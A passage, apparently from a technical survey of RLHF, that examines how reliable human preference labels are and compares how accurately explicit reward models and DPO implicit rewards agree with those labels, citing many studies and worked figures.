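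This assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that raters are unanimous on 40% of pairs and split evenly on the other 60%. Agreement is again 70%, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. But the best reward now gets the unanimous pairs and half of the others right, so its ceiling is only 70%.

These two cases are the extremes. Let m = 2p − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous pair. Then agreement is (1 + average of m²)/2, and the ceiling is (1 + average of m)/2. Since m lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of m² and at most the square root of that average. For an agreement rate a, this gives

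a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

| Study | Agreement | Ceiling on single-rater labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Tracing How Annotators Think* (new raters against original labels) | 59% | 59–71% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 72% | 72–83% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (training labellers) | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (without ties) | 81% | 81–89% |

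InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferred response in 72.4% of comparisons by the labellers whose judgements they were trained on, and in 69.6% of comparisons by other labellers. If the test pairs were about as hard as those used to measure agreement between labellers, we can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether 72.4% is close to the highest achievable accuracy or more than ten points below it. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, more often than people agreed with each other. A judge could reach that rate by siding with the majority more often than a typical person does.

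Collecting several votes per pair helps narrow the range. If all pairs are equally hard and two raters agree 70% of the time, a majority of three raters picks the more popular answer 91% of the time, which becomes the new ceiling. If the disagreement comes entirely from pairs on which raters split evenly, extra votes don't raise the ceiling, because the majority on those pairs is still equally likely to favor either answer.

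For the Reddit summaries, using the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have risen to about 78% if all the pairs had been equally hard, and not at all if they had been a mixture of unanimous pairs and even splits. The ceiling was therefore probably close to the top of its range, although the pairs did vary in difficulty. The researchers' agreement with each other ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest.

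How strongly raters say they prefer an answer may help identify close calls. In an audit of the HelpSteer3 dataset, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found evidence that this stated strength helps predict whether another rater would choose the same answer.

### Datasets that remove disagreement

Some datasets report much higher agreement because their developers first drop many of the disagreements. The usual measure is weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers removed untrusted annotators and kept only the three ratings that agreed most, out of up to five per answer.

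Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs. They recruited people with relevant degrees, work experience or language skills, which should improve the labels. But they kept only the three closest ratings for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Selecting ratings this way can produce agreement even when the ratings are random. For example, if five people each toss a coin, at least three of the coins will always match.

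Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed the individual annotations in HelpSteer2, including those for pairs that the public release had left out. Agreement between raters' preferences, measured by kappa, was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. Raters favoured opposite answers on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight or a tie.

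Most of this disagreement didn't look like carelessness. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the disputed pairs by hand and found that differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%, respectively. Other disputes arose because the prompt had two sensible readings or raters disagreed about whether the model should have refused.

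If people disagree because their tastes differ, the accuracy ceiling applies only to a reward that gives an answer the same score for every user. A reward that took account of who was asking could exceed it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a reward can miss when it ignores the user. A language model wrote two answers to each question, one that met a particular user's wishes and one that deliberately did not. Human raters gave both answers high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The best reward model, which had no information about the user, picked the answer that suited the user 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject.

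### Errors that raters share

Averaging many votes can't remove a bias that the raters share. Agreement rates can't reveal it either, because raters who are misled in the same way will agree with each other.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for such a bias in judgements of factual accuracy. They first had crowd workers check 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, while other workers rated the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

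They then tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and collected ratings for 1,500 outputs. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, again checked for errors. For comparison, the three researchers carefully checked 300 of these outputs themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

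| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers rated the assertive answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, but the researchers found the reverse. Hiring more crowd workers would have made the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

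Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), though this doesn't show which caused the other. The study's main weakness is that its "experts" were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing for. Still, the reversal is large, and other studies suggest something similar. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared visitors' votes with those of experts who checked facts with a search engine. Visitors agreed with experts 73% to 83% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 79% to 90%. The paper attributes most of the gap to factual errors that visitors missed.

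### Length and formatting in Arena votes

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a strength for each one to visitors' votes with the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the organisation that ran the site, added the differences in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ · style difference)

The style difference covers length and the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The regression estimates a weight γ for each of these features along with each model's strength, so that a model gets less credit for winning with longer or more heavily formatted answers.

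Length had the largest weight, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headers at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. In an otherwise even contest, one unit of the normalised length difference would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while one unit of any other feature would change the chance by less than one percentage point. Even so, the ranking changed noticeably. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

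*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a 2025 extension by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone to the analysis. Length again had the largest weight. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this comparison doesn't adjust for which models wrote them.

The regression shows that long answers win more often than the models' estimated strengths would predict. Voters may like length for its own sake, or longer answers may contain more useful information, and the regression can't separate these explanations. If longer answers are more informative, the adjustment removes some real quality along with the style. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomised trials.

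Telling annotators to focus on substance may reduce the influence of style on their judgements. Nvidia's annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) were given this guidance, and only 5.9% of their written reasons mentioned style. But this is weak evidence, because people don't always know what swayed them.

### Which humans?

How well a reward model or judge model agrees with human ratings can depend heavily on who gave the ratings. SummEval is a set of machine-written summaries with separate ratings from experts and crowd workers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found that the same judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's. A panel of three experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The experts' ratings separated the systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowd's ratings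 depended mainly on which article was being summarised.

Other comparisons show a smaller gap. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models and crowd workers with human coders on text-labelling tasks from 14 published papers. On a scale where 0 is chance, average agreement with the coders was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd. The models agreed with the coders more than the crowd did on 11 of the 14 papers. For conversations with images, *VisionArena* (2024) found that users agreed with experts 72% of the time and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time, excluding ties. Model rankings based on the two groups' votes had a correlation of 0.87.

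The gap can be wide in emotional conversations, where a reply that sounds kind may be a poor one. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined conversations with replies that experts called dismissive. In 48% of these conversations, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding, while no two experts disagreed in that way.

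Averaging removes some of the noise in lay ratings. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two lay raters agreed at only 0.27 on how well a reply soothed someone, but the average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating at 0.53. Two experts agreed at 0.80.

Experts don't always agree either. In the same study, their agreement fell to 0.40 on the hardest of the three qualities they rated. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health experts disagreed about the safety of answers because they followed different clinical philosophies. An average of their scores might not represent any of those philosophies.

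### When the same person answers twice

Even a reward tailored to one rater can't reliably predict that person's choices if they change from one day to the next. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined cases where people had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings. In 136 of 683 cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers argue that people sometimes have no preference and give a number because the task requires one.

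They also found that in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. Removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters were not necessarily right, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 will look consistent, and that alone would link consistency with harsher ratings. Filtering also doesn't always help, since leaving out labellers with low agreement did not improve the reward model in the Reddit project.

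Human standards can also drift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. It also rose among returning voters, so new visitors can't explain all of the increase. But among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend. This is a good reason to collect comparisons instead of scores, especially if the labels need to stay valid for a long time.

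### Are votes the preference, or a proxy for it?

Some researchers treat votes as the preference itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, uses 16,038 Arena votes as the ground truth for human preference. It avoids labels from experts and judge models because these could introduce bias, and it treats the pooled votes as an unbiased estimate of what people prefer. On this view, style should count towards the score, because clear formatting makes an answer easier to use and an expert who dislikes bulleted lists has no more authority than a user who likes them. The benchmark also tests whether reward models score correct answers higher on questions with checkable solutions.

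Others see a vote as a rough measure of what someone would endorse with more time or knowledge. Hosking and colleagues take this view and argue that a pleasing answer may not be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many votes between clearly better and worse answers reflect stable preferences, but doubt that votes on questions about values do.

Some evidence suggests that people change their minds when they think further. In the Reddit project, researchers who discussed their comparisons agreed about 95% of the time. On MT-Bench, raters who saw a GPT-4 judgement that differed from their own were willing to change their vote in 34% of cases. Neither result proves that the revised judgements were better. People may defer to a colleague, and a confident explanation from GPT-4 could mislead them just as a confident answer can.

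The two sides should find it easier to agree about factual errors than about style. People who vote for a false answer because they believe it would probably want to take the vote back if they learned the truth, but people who vote for a longer answer may still prefer it after an hour's thought. Style control can't distinguish a preference for length that people would keep after reflection from one they wouldn't. A better test would have the same people vote twice, first quickly and then with plenty of time and a reliable fact-check.

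The choice between these views affects which rewards count as valid. If votes are the preference, a reward is valid when it predicts new votes by the people it is meant to serve. If votes are a proxy, high accuracy on votes is not enough, and a less accurate reward may be better. Suppose the majority's quick vote and its considered judgement differ on 15 of 100 pairs. On a test set of quick majority votes, a reward that always matches the quick vote will score 100%, and one that always matches the considered judgement will score 85%. On a test set of considered judgements, the scores would be reversed.

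## How well do explicit and implicit rewards agree with preference labels?

An explicit reward model can disagree with many of the human labels it learned from. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) scored all 160,800 preference pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to make models more helpful and less harmful. They used a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, whose training data had included HH-RLHF. On 26% of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected.

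Revel and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the reward model, which OpenAssistant had trained only on data other than HH-RLHF. Its reward accuracy was 57%, so training on HH-RLHF added 17 points. This training corrected the order of the two scores on 26% of pairs but reversed a correct order on another 8%.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate the helpfulness and harmlessness of each answer, and it found no difference between the two answers in 73% of pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had scored correctly, but on only 34% of those that both had scored wrongly. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model were trained separately, yet they often disagreed with the same human labels. Those labels could be noise, or the models could share a bias. The researchers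 read some of the pairs themselves and often couldn't tell the answers apart, which supports noise as the explanation for at least part of the dataset.

The reward model was also sensitive to wording. When another language model reworded a random 1% of the dataset without changing the meaning, accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. Of the changes the researchers measured, only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect.

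### Accuracy on new pairs

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's project on summarising Reddit posts with open models of three sizes. Their explicit reward models agreed with human labels on 62.8% of held-out pairs with 1 billion parameters, 66.9% with 2.8 billion and 68.9% with 6.9 billion. The test was harder than the training data because it compared summaries from a much wider range of systems.

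Accuracy varied widely around these averages. The smallest model was right on 51% of pairs in one batch of labels and 77% in another. Accuracy also varied with the confidence raters recorded on a scale from 1 to 9. For the largest model, it was 80% at 1, 58% at 6 and 77% at 9. Accuracy falls steadily from both ends of the scale towards the middle, and no pair has a rating of 5. Huang and colleagues read 1 as very low confidence and found the high accuracy there surprising, but we'd expect this pattern if 1 and 9 both marked strong preferences, one for each summary. The reward model would then be doing well when the choice is clear and only a little better than chance when it is close.

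### What do reward models memorise?

A reward model can get a training pair right because it has learned something general about good answers or because it has memorised the pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training the same small Llama reward model on 25 different subsets of a dataset. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They then computed

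memorisation = average probability of the correct choice when the pair is in the training data − average probability when it is not

If a reward model gives the chosen answer a 90% chance of winning when trained on the pair and a 60% chance when not, the pair's memorisation score is the difference, 0.3. The researchers calculated this score for pairs in two datasets with human labels, PRISM and Community, and looked for features of the answers that predicted it.

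In PRISM, the answers came from 21 language models. The reward models learned to recognise the style of the models that people usually liked, and scored those models' answers higher. They therefore tended to get a pair wrong when the rater preferred an unpopular model's answer, unless they had trained on that pair. In Community, they couldn't use style this way because every answer to a prompt came from the same model. There, the reward models did worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

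Length had a similar effect. The reward models did well on unseen pairs when the chosen answer was longer or more complex, but they mostly had to memorise pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs often had a very brief chosen answer, sometimes a single word. The reward models also generalised well to pairs in which the chosen answer complied with the request, but they had to memorise those in which people preferred a refusal.

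Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorized easy pairs more than difficult ones. The more strongly a person had preferred the chosen answer, the better the models did on that pair after training on it, while their performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. The training loss helps to explain this, because it keeps falling as the margin grows, even on pairs the model already gets right. Margins that follow the strength of preference on the training data may therefore fail to do so on new data.

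The study reports only associations, and five held-out runs per pair give a noisy estimate. It didn't test implicit rewards, and its reward models had only 1 billion parameters, although a smaller run with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Still, it gives a good reason to distrust accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset. Those pairs come from the same language models and the same group of raters, so the shortcuts still work there but are less likely to work on a different dataset.

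### Comparing explicit and implicit rewards on the same data

Lin and colleagues relied mainly on this kind of test in their comparison. They trained explicit reward models and DPO policies from three language models: Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each one on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes or UltraFeedback. They then tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

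The two kinds of reward were about equally accurate on new pairs from the dataset used for training, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at most. The implicit reward usually fell behind on other datasets even when it had done better on new pairs from the training dataset. For example, with Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, it led by 3.6 points on new HH-RLHF pairs but trailed by 2 points on other datasets.

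Humans labelled four of the six datasets, and GPT-4 labelled the other two. The explicit reward's lead could therefore have come from better agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people. Lin and colleagues give results by dataset for Gemma-2B. The table below averages these results over the training sets, excluding tests on the dataset used for training.

| Test set | Who chose the better answer | Explicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
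|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 56.1% | 54.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | People | 70.9% | 66.9% |
| Summaries | People | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| WebGPT (answers to questions from Reddit) | People | 60.3% | 58.5% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 68.8% | 66.0% |

The explicit reward led on all six, and by about as much on human labels as on GPT-4 labels, though the implicit reward was ahead in four of the 15 combinations of training set and test set. These figures are only a rough check, because they are for the smallest model and give a somewhat narrower gap than the paper's overall averages. They also show that neither reward transfers well, since both were right only 55% to 60% of the time on three of the four human-labelled sets.

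Changing the dataset changes both the prompts and the answers, so Lin and colleagues also varied them separately with Gemma-2B. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same group of people. In the other, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used Llama 3 models to generate new answers and GPT-4 to label them. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests.

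Huang and colleagues found the same gap with human labels in their summary project. They trained the DPO models on the same pairs, in the same order and with the same learning rate as the explicit reward models. The implicit reward was less accurate at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. A shared learning rate may not suit both methods equally well, but Huang and colleagues suggest that the gap also comes from how each method changes its score. An explicit reward model produces its score at the end of the answer, and a small change to its last layer can change that score a lot. DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to have the same effect.

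A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), shows a larger gap between explicit and implicit rewards, though its labels don't come from human votes. Language models wrote four answers in different styles and then a prompt to suit each one, such as a request for a precise legal definition or for an explanation aimed at teenagers. The correct answer is the one the prompt was written to suit, and the reward has to score it highest. People checked a random 20% of the items. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 project got 62.7% of pairs right, and the implicit reward of a DPO model with the same backbone got 55.4%.

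### How one training step changes each reward

The gap is surprising because the two rewards can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause by working out how a training step on a single preference pair changes the reward of another answer.

A language model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers called a hidden representation, written h below. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model multiplies the representation of the whole answer by a list of weights and adds up the results. Suppose that training changes only those weights. One step on a preference pair then changes the reward of a new answer by

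η · g · h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

Here η is the learning rate, and g is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong choice, so pairs it gets badly wrong have more effect. The product of two representations is large when they point in similar directions, so the new answer's reward rises if its representation is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's. Words matter only through the representation, so the reward can rise even if the new answer shares no words with the chosen one.

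For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from the training answer. Each term multiplies the representations of the text before the two tokens by a coefficient:

ρ = (1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − P(new token in the training context) − P(training token in the new context) + overlap

The overlap measures how similar the model's predictions are in the two contexts. Terms for the chosen answer count positively and terms for the rejected answer negatively. If the two tokens match, ρ is positive and the implicit reward behaves much like the explicit one. If they differ, ρ can be negative, most likely when each token would have been a natural choice in the other's place. Training on one wording can then lower the reward of another wording with the same meaning.

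To see why, suppose a model answers a question with one of four words, and a training pair marks "Yes" as chosen and "No" as rejected. A small training step on the model's last layer raises the raw score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No" by the same amount. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so those of the other two words change too.

| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in log-probability (relative size) |
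|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | 50% | +0.6 |
| Sure | 30% | −0.4 |
| No (rejected) | 10% | −1.4 |
| Nope | 10% | −0.4 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes" here, but its implicit reward falls by exactly as much as that of "Nope", so the model has learned nothing about which of these two answers is better. An explicit reward model with good representations would raise the reward for "Sure" along with "Yes" and lower the reward for "Nope" along with "No".

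Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assumed that the representations stay fixed, that every training answer is a single token and that both kinds of reward can fit the training data perfectly. If neither token in a test pair appeared as an answer in training, the two tokens' implicit rewards remain tied however long training lasts, so accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50%, counting a tie as half right. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly every such pair that a particular straight boundary between the chosen and rejected representations would rank correctly. Its accuracy on these pairs therefore depends on how well the original language model's representations are organised.

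Real answers have many tokens, and training normally changes the representations too. So the theorem shows one way implicit rewards can fail, but not how often they do in practice.

### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

To test the idea on full sentences, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and always labelled the agreeing answers as chosen. They trained both kinds of reward from four small language models, this time updating all the weights, and then tested them on paraphrases of the eight answers.

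Both rewards scored 100% on the original wording, including on new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward still scored 100%, while the implicit reward scored about 2%. That is far worse than guessing, so the implicit reward had learned to score paraphrases of disagreement above paraphrases of agreement, as the negative coefficients would allow. The test is extreme because the training data contained only eight different answers. With more varied data, a new answer would usually share many words with training answers.

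Razin and colleagues then used ordinary datasets and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
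| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward did better when the answers covered similar content in different words. The clearest case is the fifth row, where it was almost always right about maths answers from another source and the implicit reward was close to guessing. The explicit reward also did better on new UltraFeedback pairs, which Razin and colleagues also attribute to the change in wording, since new answers to similar prompts differ partly in how they are worded. Lin and colleagues found a much smaller gap on new UltraFeedback pairs, between 0 and 3 points, perhaps partly because they had tuned the settings of both methods on that dataset.

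GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels, and the maths and code labels depend on which solution is correct, so none of these labels are human votes. But the study's main purpose is to explain how the two rewards generalise from the same labels, which doesn't require human votes.

The third row is harder to explain. After training on chat, the implicit reward was about 10 points better on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause to future work. *RM-Bench* (2024) found a similar advantage on a benchmark that covers chat, safety, maths and code. It compared explicit reward models with DPO models trained on the same four preference datasets. The implicit reward was more accurate for all four, by between 2 points (62.1% against 60.1% after training on HH-RLHF) and 5 points (57.5% against 52.2% after training on Arena votes). The benchmark's labels mark which answer is better in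 substance, and they come from how the researchers built the pairs, not from human votes.

The implicit reward doesn't always do better after a change of domain, however. Lin and colleagues tested their Gemma-2B rewards on reasoning problems from RewardBench. The implicit reward led by 74% to 62% after training on Arena votes, but the explicit reward led by 83% to 72% after training on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues, who also trained on UltraFeedback, found the opposite on maths and code. Nobody has isolated what determines which reward does better.

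Errors in computing the implicit reward can also make it look worse than it is. When *RM-Bench* left the reference model out of the formula, accuracy fell to between 45% and 54%. *RewardBench* (2024) reports that using a similar but wrong reference model reduced accuracy to about the level of random guessing. Developers don't always document which reference model they used, so outsiders can't always score a published DPO model correctly.

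### Is it because generating is harder than checking?

Before Razin and colleagues' study, some researchers had suspected another cause, which was that a DPO model must write answers as well as score them. Writing a correct proof is usually harder than recognising one. If a model had to learn to write good answers before its implicit reward could identify them, the implicit reward would lag behind an explicit one on difficult tasks.

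Razin and colleagues showed that this argument fails, because the implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how high it is. A policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. If the reference model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer, the trained model could have a chance of less than three in a billion and still rank every pair correctly.

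They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe finding one is hard in general. Each prompt described a network, with a valid route as the chosen answer and an invalid one as the rejected answer. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%. The same DPO models could not write a single valid route, even for the networks in their training data.

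This is strong evidence that a model need not be able to generate good answers for its implicit reward to rank them above worse ones. The difficulty of generating answers may still affect the quality of a DPO model's own answers, but that is a separate question from reward accuracy. Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes of the gap. They trained explicit rewards on the representations at every token of the answer, and implicit rewards without a reference model. Neither change accounted for the gap.

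### Using implicit rewards to label new data

An implicit reward that is a few points less accurate may still be accurate enough to use. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used it to create new training data in a method they call DICE. It starts with a model that has already had one round of DPO, and each further round works as follows:

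1. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. The implicit reward scores them, with a penalty for length.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a new preference pair.
4. The model trains on a mixture of these pairs and the original preference data, again using DPO.

The length penalty was necessary because, without it, the answers that the implicit reward ranked highest were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it ranked lowest. Chen and colleagues chose the penalty that brought this difference close to zero.

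After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for a model based on Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 27.6% for one based on Llama 3 8B. More training alone doesn't explain these gains, because when Chen and colleagues continued to train the Mistral-based model on the original pairs, its win rate fell to 5% by the second round. Asking the model to judge its own answers in words gave 15.4% after one round, compared with 19.0% for DICE. The implicit reward therefore seems to have supplied useful labels, at least by the standards of GPT-4 Turbo, which judged these comparisons. The gains did not continue beyond three rounds.

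Chen and colleagues also measured agreement directly by asking GPT-4o to pick the better answer in each of 500 pairs generated by the Mistral-based model. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs. An explicit reward model with the same starting model and training data agreed on 62.4%, and another explicit reward model, trained on a much larger set of preferences, agreed on 65.6%.

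This looks like the reverse of what Lin and colleagues found, and an implicit reward may well have an advantage on answers from its own policy. But the comparison favored the implicit reward, because the 500 pairs came from the dataset that DICE had built. Each pair contained the answers that the length-adjusted implicit reward had ranked first and last out of 16, so the pairs were chosen for a wide gap in implicit reward but not in explicit reward. Randomly chosen pairs and human labels would make a fairer test.

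The implicit reward can also help select data that is already labelled. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the implicit reward margin to estimate the difficulty of each preference pair and keeps 10% of the pairs. Explicit reward models trained on these pairs beat those trained on the full dataset in more than two thirds of cases on RewardBench. Selection is less demanding than labelling, because the original labels still determine which answer counts as better.

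Agreement with preference labels doesn't guarantee better answers, though. On HH-RLHF, *Ultra-DPO* (2026) found that DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving after the model's win rate had peaked and begun to fall.

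## Does a more accurate implicit reward mean better answers?

Reward accuracy takes little compute to track during DPO training because it needs only the probabilities of existing answers. Early in training, the model's own answers often improve as reward accuracy rises, but several studies have found that accuracy can keep rising after those answers have started to lose more comparisons.

### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

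The worked example from the first section shows part of the reason. After training, the implicit reward scores the chosen answer A above the rejected answer B, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. But the pair counts as incorrect for ranking accuracy, because the policy still gives B a higher log-probability (−100) than A (−110).

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen and colleagues argue that ranking accuracy matters more in practice, since a model draws its answers from its own probabilities and not from their ratio to the reference model's. They worked out how far the DPO loss on a pair has to fall before the ranking is right. Let c be the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected answer:

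c = log(π_ref(rejected|x) / π_ref(chosen|x))

The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

The reward margin equals β times the sum of c and the policy's own log-ratio in favour of the chosen answer, so that log-ratio is zero or more exactly when the margin is at least βc. A larger margin always means a lower loss.

In the example, the reference model's log-probabilities were −120 for A and −95 for B, so c is 25. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.693 to about 0.079 before the model ranks A above B. It has fallen only to about 0.20, which is 80% of the required drop, so the ranking is still wrong. The table shows how quickly the required loss falls as c grows, again with β = 0.1.

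| c | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Implied chance that a rater prefers the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 73.1% |
| 25 | 0.079 | 92.4% |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 99.995% |

Values of c well above 100 occur in real data. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user says thanks and mentions planning to look up reviews of a VPN service. The rejected answer is "You're welcome." and the chosen one is a long paragraph of further advice. The long answer has a much lower total probability because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Here c was 458. With β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ for the model to give the chosen answer the higher probability. After training, the loss averaged 3.05, higher than at the start.

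### How often do models rank answers correctly?

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for a range of open models and found that most preference-tuned ones scored below 60% on common preference datasets. Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, ranked 46% of held-out HH-RLHF pairs correctly. Scores below 50% are partly due to length, because people tend to choose the longer answer. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens raised the figure to 52%, but a model doesn't draw its answers from those averages, so it's unclear what the adjusted figure means in practice.

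DPO itself seems to change the ranking very little. In tests of two models, Tulu 2 and Zephyr, before and after DPO, ranking accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on HH-RLHF and on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human votes per pair.

They then trained three models of their own on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each, and tracked how the rankings of individual training pairs changed. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit.

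These figures sound worse than they are. A log-probability of −100 is a chance of about one in 10⁴³, so the model in the example will practically never write either A or B word for word. It could rank "You're welcome." above every individual long answer and still write a long answer nearly every time, because there are so many possible long answers. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. It is more useful for checking how DPO has changed the probabilities, and it shows that the loss can fall while most rankings stay the same.

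### Gain over the reference model

Even perfect training can leave a pair in the wrong order. If α is the share of all raters who would choose A, and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, then Chen and colleagues show that the best policy for both DPO and RLHF satisfies

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x) · (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

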